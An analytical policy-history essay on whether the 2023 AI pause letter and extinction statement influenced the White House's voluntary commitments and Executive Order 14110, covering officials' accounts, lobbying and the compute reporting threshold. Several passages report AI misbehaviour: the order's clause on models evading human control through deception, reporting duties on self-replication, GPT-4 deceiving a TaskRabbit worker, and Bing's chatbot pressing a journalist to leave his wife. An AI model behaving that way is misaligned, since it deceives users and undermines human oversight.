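The press answers prove only that the White House knew of the pause letter by 30 March and of the extinction statement by the afternoon it appeared. They do, however, show that officials preferred to discuss AI as a set of present harms and security risks that the government was already dealing with.

These statements are much less reliable about who influenced whom, because officials wrote them to claim prior leadership. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint of October 2022, and Harris said in London that she and Biden had acted "before generative AI captured global attention". Kirby went furthest, claiming that the administration had taken AI seriously since coming into office. Biden took office in January 2021, more than twenty months before the Blueprint, and some of his outside advisers thought he was neglecting AI even after it appeared. An administration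 that the letter had prompted to act would have made the same claims, because otherwise it would have had to admit that it had been slow.

The questions may have had more effect than the answers. Each one gave the press office a reason to find out what the administration was doing about AI and to agree on something to say. A thin reply, like Jean-Pierre's in March, was also a reason to have more to announce next time. An attention effect could work this way, but the transcripts cannot show whether anyone in the White House reacted like that.

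## What officials later said had moved them

In the week Biden signed the order, the officials who had run the White House's work on AI began telling journalists what had driven it, and one was still giving interviews about it in late 2025. They cited ChatGPT, faked pictures and voices, regret over social media, a Tom Cruise film and their own earlier policies. They did not name the pause letter or the extinction statement, but Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work, mentioned a meeting with a campaign group, two of whose founders had signed the pause letter.

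### Reed, Zients and the lesson of social media

Reed spoke to Boak and O'Brien of the Associated Press, whose article came out on the morning of the signing. He said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The president had seen AI-made pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice. Boak and O'Brien trace two of Biden's priorities to these experiences. He wanted companies to label and watermark AI-made material, and he wanted to protect older people from phone scammers who imitate a relative's voice.

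An account that connects an experience with a particular policy is better evidence than a general claim to have been worried. Reed's story gives another reason why watermarking became a priority, besides the Future of Life Institute's request for it in the pause letter. Someone who compared only the documents might credit the letter with that part of the order. But Reed's story explains only why Biden cared about watermarking, and someone else may have brought him the proposal.

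Reed also talked to Politico, which profiled him that week as Biden's "AI whisperer". He again brought up voice cloning and scams, along with the government's failure to regulate social media. He cited a spring 2023 meeting with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit co-founded by the former Google employee Tristan Harris.

Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, gave the Associated Press a similar account of Biden's thinking, recalling that the president had told him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden also believed that the government had been late to deal with social media. Reed worked from 2015 to 2020 with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, according to its *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. He was therefore probably ready to distrust the technology industry's next big product well before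 anyone wrote a letter about it.

However, regret over social media can't explain the timing, because it was as good a reason to act on AI in 2021 as in spring 2023. Something else must have made action urgent, and Reed's and Zients's accounts are compatible with several possibilities, including ChatGPT, the fakes, Tristan Harris and the letter.

Reed told the Associated Press that he and Biden spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. If Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film opened in American cinemas in July 2023, after Diamond had reported on 20 June that officials were preparing executive orders, so it can hardly have prompted the order, and Reed did not claim that it had. But the film is the only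 part of his account that involves AI escaping human control, which is what many of the pause letter's signatories feared. If the letter had made Biden think about that danger, this was a natural place for Reed to mention it.

The outside pressure on the White House that Boak and O'Brien describe came from Democratic allies such as labour and civil rights groups, which wanted the policy to deal with harm that AI was already doing. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, met officials to argue that the government should hold "the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable". Such groups could offer more votes and volunteers to a president running for re-election than the people who wrote the two warnings could.

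### Prabhakar's demonstration

Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, remembers showing Biden ChatGPT. As Harry Booth recounts in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), they asked the chatbot about a fairly obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case as if to a first-grader, write a legal brief and write a song. Biden immediately asked how people would use it, what other countries were doing and what the risks were, and "then we were off to the races", Prabhakar said.

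This is probably the session with the Springsteen song, which Diamond placed in early April 2023. Booth suggests that the order might not have happened without the session. That is hard to believe, because by Diamond's account AI was already a priority. Booth was also profiling Prabhakar for a list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and writers of such profiles have to credit their subjects with making something happen.

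Prabhakar's story is good evidence that ChatGPT impressed Biden, but not of who arranged the demonstration or why it happened then, about four months after ChatGPT's release. His staff may have wanted to prepare him for the science council's meeting on 4 April. They may also have arranged it because the pause letter had been widely covered the week before, in which case the letter influenced Biden, possibly without his knowing.

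### Buchanan and the work before ChatGPT

Ben Buchanan, a former Georgetown professor, joined the White House in 2021 and became its special adviser on AI in June 2023. He has given the longest accounts, and he mainly argues that the administration was paying attention to AI all along. On a Washington AI Network podcast (2024), he said it had been "into AI even before ChatGPT". In *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, he cited two steps from October 2022, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the limits on selling advanced chips to China. He said the order was narrower than the Blueprint but made much of the same vision more concrete.

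That description fits the order's provisions on health care, hiring and housing, which Buchanan listed. It is a much poorer fit for the reporting duty, which had no counterpart in the Blueprint.

The chip controls are better evidence that some officials cared about the most powerful models before the warnings. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalled that he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that compute mattered for national security. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them when most people were thinking about Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The White House therefore had people who understood large training runs. But a government can want to keep chips from the Chinese military without planning to make American companies report what they train, a requirement the White House introduced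 in 2023.

Buchanan also described what had drawn other people's attention to AI. Biden had seen a deepfake of himself that he could not tell from the real thing, and Buchanan remembered him calling this "a catalyzing thing". On ChinaTalk, Buchanan added that "the Kevin Roose article in the New York Times in 2023" had brought AI to a new group of non-technical people.

Roose wrote at least two articles that year that Buchanan could have meant. In February he described a long conversation in which the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In May he reported on the extinction statement. Buchanan almost certainly meant the first, because he mentioned it straight after ChatGPT's release and it caused a much greater stir among people who did not follow AI. That article came out about five weeks before the pause letter, so his mention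 of it supports the common-cause explanation. If he meant the second, he was crediting one of the warnings with spreading the alarm.

In March 2025 Buchanan discussed his fears about future systems in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He said that in the White House he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear". He recalled that the AI laboratories made few specific requests but kept telling officials to get ready for something very powerful. Buchanan did not mention the extinction statement, but the heads of several laboratories had signed it, so the government may have been hearing a version of the same warning in private.

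Klein, a New York Times journalist, said he thought people who care about AI safety had influenced the administration. Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied it, but he had little chance to, because Klein went straight on to play a recording of the investor Marc Andreessen and asked about that instead.

### Reasons to leave the campaigners out

Officials had political reasons not to credit the pause letter. Buchanan told Klein that he and his colleagues had studied the early American railways and discussed them with Biden. Frequent crashes put people off trains until air brakes, signalling and standard track gauges made them safer. At CSIS he said the same was true of AI: "you can go faster when you go safer." The administration defended its rules as a way to speed AI up, and crediting people who had asked for a halt would not have helped that case.

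Critics were also ready to use any such admission against the White House. In Politico's profile, Rob Atkinson accused it of joining a "tech panic". Atkinson was president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually argues for light regulation. Reed replied that his job was to "lose sleep over both" present and future harms. That doesn't really address Atkinson's complaint that Reed was worrying too much, though it does answer people who thought he was worrying about the wrong dangers.

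Reed's language gives some support to Atkinson's view that public fear carried the White House along. Reed called voice cloning "terrifying" and said that Biden was alarmed. If Atkinson is right, the two warnings probably added to that fear, which would be an attention effect. The policy itself suggests less panic. Officials never ordered a moratorium, and Buchanan told Klein that some chief executives described sharing their safety test results as one day of an employee's work. By then Buchanan had good reason to make the burden sound small, but a panicked White House would probably have asked for more than test results and reports.

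By the time of the Klein interview, the politics had become even more awkward. Trump had revoked the order, and Musk, the pause letter's most famous signatory, was working for him. In the recording that Klein played, Andreessen claimed that Biden's staff had told him they would let only two or three large companies develop AI. Buchanan disputed that this had been the administration's policy, and agreeing that safety campaigners inspired the order would have made his case harder to argue.

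Officials did credit some outsiders, though. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the voluntary commitment to publish reports about new models was "a big idea that came out of civil society". Days after the signing, aides said that Barack Obama had helped with the order (Landers and Barr, 2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*). Reed named Tristan Harris's group. The officials' silence about the warnings is therefore a little more telling than if they had claimed every idea as their own.

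That silence from Reed, Zients, Prabhakar and Buchanan should not count as four independent pieces of evidence, because they worked together and repeat one another's lines. Zients attributed the remark about "normal government pace" to Biden in October 2023, and Buchanan used versions of it in 2024 and 2025. Reed and Buchanan both dwell on the president's reaction to a fake of himself.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials influenced by the warnings would leave them out of an interview 80 per cent of the time, and officials not influenced by them 95 per cent of the time. If the four accounts were fully independent, four omissions would be about half as likely if the warnings had mattered as if they had not (0.8⁴ ÷ 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.5). Someone who began at even odds would then put the probability of influence at 33 per cent. If the four are repeating one shared account, the ratio is 0.84 and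 the probability falls only to 46 per cent. The right figure is probably closer to 46 per cent.

The accounts are also suspiciously neat. Each has one vivid scene (a song, a fake dog, a submarine), while Boak and O'Brien describe months of work that included two Cabinet discussions of AI and two sessions of the science council. People remember scenes better than meetings, and journalists prefer to print them. Which story an official tells also depends on who is asking. Buchanan talked mostly about chips and China to ChinaTalk, which covers both subjects, and about human-level AI to Klein, who had invited him to discuss it. The stories may still be true, but they would easily leave out an influence that lacked a vivid scene, such as a week of newspaper coverage.

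Officials also have a personal interest in presenting the commitments and the order as their own initiative. When Common Sense Media announced that it had hired Reed, it credited him with leading the effort behind both. Buchanan told ChinaTalk he was proud that the White House had taken some of its biggest steps "before the whole world woke up", an achievement that would be less impressive if outside warnings had prompted it. He also disclosed in that interview that he advises Anthropic and other companies.

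### Signatories who had the White House's ear

The best evidence of a link between the campaign and the officials is Reed's meeting with the Center for Humane Technology. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* lists Tristan Harris among the pause letter's signatories, and OODA Loop lists his co-founder Aza Raskin as well. The early list contained some false names, but theirs are very unlikely to be among them, since both men were publicly campaigning on the dangers of AI at the time. Harris said in a talk in March that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AI.

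Reed placed the meeting only in "spring". If it took place before 22 March, Tristan Harris, a future signatory, helped to alarm Reed, the official in charge, before the letter existed. If it took place in April or May, the letter's publicity may have helped Harris to get the appointment or made Reed take him more seriously. Even then the letter was probably not essential. Reed would have had good reason to see Harris anyway, because Harris had spent years criticising social media companies, a subject Reed had also worked on at Common Sense Media.

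Tristan Harris met the president too. Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, passed on the White House's list of the eight outside guests at Biden's San Francisco meeting:

- Tristan Harris
- Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media
- Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI
- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence
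- the Stanford professors Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich
- Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist
- Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy

At least one pause signatory was therefore in the room, along with people who cared more about bias, children or education. Reed was travelling with Biden that day, but he is not on the list of participants.

Reporters left the room at 1.17 pm and Biden's motorcade left the hotel at 2.50, so the private discussion lasted an hour and a half at most, or under twelve minutes for each guest. In KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), an interview with Mary Louise Kelly of NPR, Tristan Harris said he had concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy". He mentioned as examples of the problem a fake video in which Biden brought back the military draft and a fake photograph of an explosion at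 the Pentagon. He said the group did not discuss specific regulations, and he did not mention raising a pause or extinction with the president.

Harris, who had called for a halt to the largest training runs, got a few minutes with the president and used them to talk about disinformation, which Biden had been mentioning since at least April. He may have judged that fakes would persuade Biden more easily than warnings of extinction would. If so, the stories Reed and Buchanan tell about fake images could reflect his influence. But Biden had plenty of other chances to see a fake of himself, and many other people were worried about fakes.

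His contacts with the president's staff may have mattered more. He told Kelly that he was having "a deep, ongoing discussion about specific proposals" with people at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and elsewhere in the administration. One example he gave was making companies liable for the harm their models do, which the pause letter had also called for. He liked the idea because it "can slow down the pace of market development". In the weeks when officials were preparing the order, then, a signatory of the letter was discussing with them how to slow AI down. He did not tell Kelly whether anyone had agreed with him.

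Musk visited the White House as well. When the host of the Washington AI Network podcast asked Buchanan about "doomsdayers" and named Musk, Buchanan replied that Musk had come in for a good conversation about AI's risks and benefits. Buchanan did not give a date, so the visit may have come after the order. He stressed that Musk runs an AI company and said officials had talked to him as they talked to any other developer. Altman and Amodei, who signed the extinction statement, also had access as company heads.

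Opponents of a pause also had access to Biden. The day before the San Francisco meeting, he attended a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, a critic of the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). Hoffman was an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board.

The list of signatories also weakens one piece of evidence for a common cause, the Center for AI and Digital Policy's request to the Federal Trade Commission in the week of the pause letter. The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, signed the letter, so the two efforts were not entirely independent.

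Reed named Tristan Harris as a reason for his concern, and none of these officials cited any other signatory as a reason for theirs. Reed's account is good evidence that a campaigner influenced the official in charge of the order, but much weaker evidence that the letter did. Harris had his own organisation and arguments, Reed was a natural ally, and Harris did not need the other signatures to get Reed's attention.

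## What the warnings asked for and what the documents contain

The voluntary commitments and the order cover several things the pause letter asked for, such as watermarks on AI-made content and tracking of the most powerful models. But neither document slows AI development, and people outside the campaign had proposed most of the shared ideas before the letter. The order comes closest to the campaigners' main fear in a single clause about AI that evades human control.

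### The requests

The six-month halt was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key laboratories, with a government moratorium if they did not agree quickly. The Future of Life Institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed them was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also listed what governments should set up:

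- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of compute
- watermarking, both to identify AI-made content and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The letter gives each of these no more than a phrase. Three weeks later, on 12 April, the Future of Life Institute published the details in a 14-page brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Under its proposals, accredited outside auditors would have to certify general-purpose models before release. Companies would get access to large amounts of compute only after a thorough risk assessment, and the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Cloud providers would check their customers' identities. Developers of general-purpose AI would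 be strictly liable for harm, meaning a victim would not have to prove negligence.

The brief also asked governments to require watermarks inside the models, because Meta could not find out who had leaked its LLaMA model in March. It cited an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, while AI had attracted nearly $100 billion of private investment in 2022. It said that if governments built national AI laboratories, at least a quarter of the resources should go to technical safety.

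The extinction statement proposes no policy, so it can't be compared with the two documents item by item.

### What the White House adopted

In the table, "adopted" means a document does in substance what the campaigners asked, and "partly" means it does so in a weaker or narrower form. The last two requests come from the April brief and the others from the letter.

| Request | Voluntary commitments | The order |
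|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Absent | Absent |
| Government moratorium if laboratories refuse | Absent | Absent |
| Shared safety protocols with outside oversight | Partly: a forum for shared standards | Partly: federal guidelines |
| New regulator for AI | Absent | Absent: a council coordinates existing agencies |
| Tracking of powerful systems and large pools of compute | Partly: public reports on new models | Adopted, as a duty to report both |
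| Watermarking to identify AI-made content | Adopted for sound and pictures | Partly: studies and guidance |
| Watermarking to trace leaked models | Absent | Absent |
| Auditing and certification | Partly: independent red-teaming | Partly: guidance on auditing |
| Liability for harm | Absent | Absent |
| Public money for technical safety research | Partly: companies' own research | Partly: government testing tools |
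| Institutions to handle disruption | Absent | Partly: studies of job losses |
| Risk assessment before access to large-scale compute | Absent | Absent |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Absent | Partly: for foreign customers |

The order adopts one of the thirteen requests in full and six in part, and omits the other six. Neither document includes any of the requested measures that would have stopped or delayed a training run. In the last of their eight commitments, the companies promise to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. The order also directs federal agencies not to impose broad bans on their staff's use of generative AI.

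The partial matches are often weak. The order told the Commerce Department to study watermarking methods and write guidance on them, but did not require companies to use them. It told NIST to produce "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", which falls far short of requiring developers to obtain a certificate before release. The new White House AI Council consisted of senior officials who were to coordinate their agencies. Two days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST, according to the tracker kept by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The new institute was to develop standards and tests, so it was not the regulator that the campaigners wanted either.

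Some of the gaps are weak evidence of what officials thought. A president can't create a regulator with new legal powers, or a general rule of liability, by executive order, because that takes an act of Congress. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the July commitments, said that managing AI would "require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". Tristan Harris was discussing liability with White House staff in June, and its absence from the order does not show that they rejected the idea.

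The commitments also include no slowdown, which is more revealing because a voluntary pledge needs only the companies' agreement, not a law. Either officials did not ask the companies to slow down, or the companies refused.

### The clause on evading human control

Neither the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) nor the text of the July commitments contains the words "pause", "extinction" or "existential". This is only weak evidence that officials ignored the warnings. An executive order consists mostly of instructions to agencies, and an instruction to prevent extinction would give an agency little to act on. Vice President Harris spoke about existential threats in London two days after the order was issued.

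The passage closest to the warnings is in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's three examples of these tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

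The word "permitting" leaves it unclear whether the evader is a model that hides its actions from its developers or a person who uses a model to fool inspectors. The other two examples already cover people who misuse AI, so this one probably refers to the model itself. If so, someone involved in the drafting took loss of control seriously enough to put it beside nuclear and biological weapons in a legal definition.

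That person could have got the idea from reading about GPT-4, without help from the campaigners. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 had already described how the model tricked the TaskRabbit worker, and the institute's April brief cites the same episode. The pause letter includes the question of whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it does not mention deception.

The order has a second, less noticed provision on losing control. Until NIST wrote guidance, companies had to report their red-teaming results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". A model that could copy itself to other computers would be hard to switch off. The July commitments have a very similar list, covering weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools, models that "self-replicate",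 and societal risks such as bias. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the companies that joined in September, repeats the item on self-replication.

The order's drafters probably took self-replication and red-teaming from the commitments, or consulted the same people. The pause letter mentions neither subject. If the campaigners influenced this part of the order, they probably did so through whoever wrote the commitments for the companies.

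The clause on deception also had little immediate effect, because at first only a model's training compute determined whether the company had to report it.

### How much of the order concerned catastrophe

Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counts 150 requirements in the order. Of these, 23, or 15 per cent, concern safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Almost as many, 21, are about hiring and keeping AI specialists in the federal government.

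The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen made a coarser list, *EO on AI*, which sorts 112 tasks by subject as follows.

| Subject | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful models and weapons risks | 16 | 14% |
| Other safety and security, such as power grids, cyber defence and labels for AI-made content | 12 | 11% |
| The government's own use of AI, including hiring | 26 | 23% |
| Innovation and competition, apart from immigration | 15 | 13% |
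| Civil rights | 12 | 11% |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 10 | 9% |
| Work with other countries | 7 | 6% |
| Workers | 5 | 4% |
| Privacy | 5 | 4% |
| Immigration | 3 | 3% |
| The White House AI Council | 1 | 1% |

Public Citizen puts all 28 safety and security tasks in one category. The split in the first two rows overstates the number of tasks about catastrophic risks, because the 16 tasks include general safety standards, checks on foreign cloud customers, screening of synthetic DNA orders and security reviews of federal data. None of the 16 is mainly about AI escaping human control. The immigration figure is too low because the list omits several visa measures, including an instruction to modernise the H-1B programme for skilled workers.

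These counts give every task the same weight, though the tasks are very unequal. One has the government's personnel office review the skills it expects of civil engineers, while another makes companies tell the government about their largest training runs. *On the Executive Order*, a commentary on LessWrong, concluded that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". The requirement for companies to report training runs is one of the exceptions, so the part of the order about powerful models was stronger than 14 per cent suggests.

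The safety tasks were also more likely to have deadlines. Stanford HAI found that 90 per cent of the requirements in the safety section had a fixed deadline, compared with 64 per cent for civil rights and 50 per cent for workers. One would expect this if the warnings had made officials more worried about safety in particular. But deadlines suit some tasks better than others. Staff can finish a report on biological weapons by a given date, while enforcing civil rights law is continuous work.

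### The campaign for present harms

After the White House announced in July that it was writing an executive order, civil rights groups also began to lobby over its contents. A coalition's 3 August letter to Biden and Harris, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, called for the order to focus on "current and potential harms", including threats to people's rights, jobs and access to essential services. The Leadership Conference's press release, *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms* (2023), asked officials to make the five principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the order's centrepiece. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sent Harris a separate letter the same day, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023).

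In Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023), the coalition argues for starting with the federal government itself because it is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology, and so has "enormous ability to shape" the AI market.

On 5 September the Center for American Progress (2023) and other groups demanded, more specifically, that the order make the Blueprint binding on the federal government's own use of AI. Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023) reports that the groups would not be satisfied if the Blueprint were only included in guidance the Office of Management and Budget was already preparing. The Conversation's *Biden's executive order puts civil rights in the middle of the AI* reports that two days later the Leadership Conference opened a centre for civil rights and technology, with Alondra Nelson, who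 helped write the Blueprint, as an adviser. On 11 October sixteen Democratic members of Congress supported the demand, echoing a call from more than 60 organisations. They wrote in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2023) that a commitment to the Blueprint would show that fundamental rights "will not take a back seat in the AI era".

These groups got part of what they wanted. The order required the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices, such as checking for discrimination and letting people appeal to a human, for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. According to the order, some of these practices are "derived from" the Blueprint. The practices were mandatory, but officials put them in the guidance that the groups had called insufficient.

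The pause letter has no match as clear as this one. The groups made a specific request in writing, weeks before the signing, and the order names the document they wanted it to use. But the lobbying may not have made much difference, because the Blueprint was the White House's own work and officials had promised the guidance in May, before any of these letters. This match is therefore doubtful evidence of influence, and the looser ones in the first table are weaker evidence.

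### What the campaigners claimed for themselves

The Future of Life Institute did not think it had won its main demand. Its *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), published on the day of the extinction statement, said that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had if anything intensified.

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (September 2023) says that the pause letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The number of signatures is some evidence that the letter enlarged the conversation, but it can't show that the letter started it. The letter's footnotes cite a January 2023 TIME article in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged caution, and an interview in which Sam Altman admitted to being "a little bit scared".

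The claim is also about public debate, not the commitments or the order. In 2024, Aguirre too stopped short of crediting the letter with the order. The Center for AI Safety announced the extinction statement before either decision, so it could not have claimed credit for them in that announcement. None of these remarks mentions a meeting, draft or official linking a warning to what the White House did.

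### Ideas older than the letter

The institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* says that its recommendations "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts". That consensus was a good reason for governments to adopt them, but it makes the campaign's influence harder to establish.

The brief cites several earlier proposals. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required checks on high-risk systems before release, in some cases by independent assessors. The plan for a national AI agency came from a December 2021 article by the economist Anton Korinek for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The campaigners had therefore taken the ideas of auditing and a regulator from others, and the White House could have done the same.

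Red-teaming is even less likely to have been borrowed from the pause letter, which does not mention it. OpenAI had testers look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before releasing the model, and the release came before the letter. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Companies Commit to White House's Call for Secure and Trusted AI* describes some of the July pledges as developing "previous commitments around testing and red teaming".

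The idea behind watermarking also predated the letter. Since 2019, California had required some chatbots to disclose that they were not human. In 2021, Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes technical standards for recording where pictures and videos come from. Microsoft was also one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments.

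In April the institute asked for identity checks on cloud customers, and in October the order told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models and ensure that foreign resellers verify who their customers are. The match does not show that officials followed the institute's brief, because Biden's staff were extending a policy that was already more than two years old. The order cites Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American computers.

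The commitments and the executive order mostly contain the parts of the letter and the brief that other people were also proposing. They have labels for AI-made content but no watermarks to trace leaked models, and testing by outsiders but no compulsory certificate. If officials had worked from the letter or the brief, some of the more unusual details should have survived. But those details were often the most burdensome for companies, so officials may have read the brief and dropped them for that reason. The pattern is moderate evidence against direct borrowing, but not against an attention effect.

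The tracking of AI systems and compute is the best remaining candidate for a borrowed idea. The letter asked for oversight of "highly capable AI systems and large pools of computational capability", and the order requires reports on both powerful models and the large computing clusters that can train them. This resemblance is closer than a general interest in safety would produce. But the institute's brief cites an earlier proposal for governments to monitor compute, which staff at Anthropic wrote with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in August 2022.

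## The compute reporting threshold and where it came from

Of the order's provisions, the requirement to report large training runs and computing clusters most resembles the pause letter, but it probably came from elsewhere. Two weeks before the letter, a former White House official suggested to a Senate committee that AI hardware be tracked. Four weeks after the letter, he proposed the legal method that the order later used. Some of Biden's staff had treated compute as the key to AI policy since at least 2021. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations appears in expert proposals but not in the letter.

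### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showed that they intended to. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, so the government could learn of a training run before it began. They also had to describe how they protected that work from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected, as well as their red-teaming results and what they had done about them.

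The order also required any company, person or organisation that acquired, built or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

The Commerce Secretary was to decide which models and clusters counted, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence, and to update the criteria regularly. Until then, the order set these levels:

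| What | Reporting level |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second |

The thresholds for models count total operations over a training run, while the threshold for clusters is in operations per second, so the two are easy to confuse. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a September 2024 Associated Press article carried by ABC News, mistakenly gave the threshold for models as 10^26 operations per second, which is the combined speed of a million clusters at the reporting threshold.

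### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The order justified the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

This was an unusual use of the act. An unsigned policy memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, apparently from spring 2023, pointed to a section that lets the president obtain information from companies to support national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure and combating terrorism. The memo called this a "novel, though credible" basis for tracking AI hardware and perhaps training runs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *White House Policy on AI* said the choice might be controversial but considered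 it warranted because such models posed real risks to national security.

The order's legal basis helps explain why it required only reports. Officials with the power to collect information can ask what a company is training, but they cannot forbid it. The memo recommended that the government license large collections of chips, large training runs and the release of powerful models. It stated that existing powers could cover parts of this, "though not robustly", and also recommended new laws and conditions on federal funding.

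The duty also applied to very few companies. *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a summary for clients by the law firm Covington, said that the requirements might not affect most AI systems.

### How much computing 10^26 operations is

A common rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

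The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with a trillion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

A model a tenth of that size would need ten times as much text.

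A cluster at the reporting level, running at its full theoretical rate, would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters are slower because chips have to wait for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of the theoretical rate, the run would take 29 days.

Few organisations could have built such a cluster in 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the speed of Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, as 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster at the reporting level would need about 320,000 A100s. The memo estimated that training the most capable models of spring 2023 had taken several thousand advanced chips and a little over a month. A company with 10,000 A100s running at full speed would have needed about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

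Heim and Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, estimate that the computing needed to reach the general threshold costs about $70 million. This excludes staff and earlier experiments, and it assumes a chip rental price they call "rather optimistic". At the same price, a biological model would reach its lower threshold for about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. According to an estimate they cite, one biological model had reached that threshold by July 2024.

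OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published by Understanding AI, reports a rumour of roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the order's threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation put the threshold at about a hundred times GPT-4's compute, but that is probably wrong, since Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that outsiders estimate to have passed 10^25 operations.

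The threshold therefore probably covered no model on the market when Biden signed the order. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would go from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 in about fourteen months, or by May 2024 counting from GPT-4's release. They seem to have taken longer, since no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold by July 2024. In September, ABC News found that no such model had been publicly released, though it thought some companies had probably started building one.

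A model may well have passed the threshold before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The best candidate is Grok 3, which xAI released four weeks later. xAI belongs to Elon Musk, the most famous signatory of the pause letter. Outside estimates put Grok 3's training compute above 10^26 operations, and a run that large takes long enough that much of it probably happened while the order was in force. If so, Grok 3 was one of the first models the rule covered.

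### Compute as a policy tool before the letter

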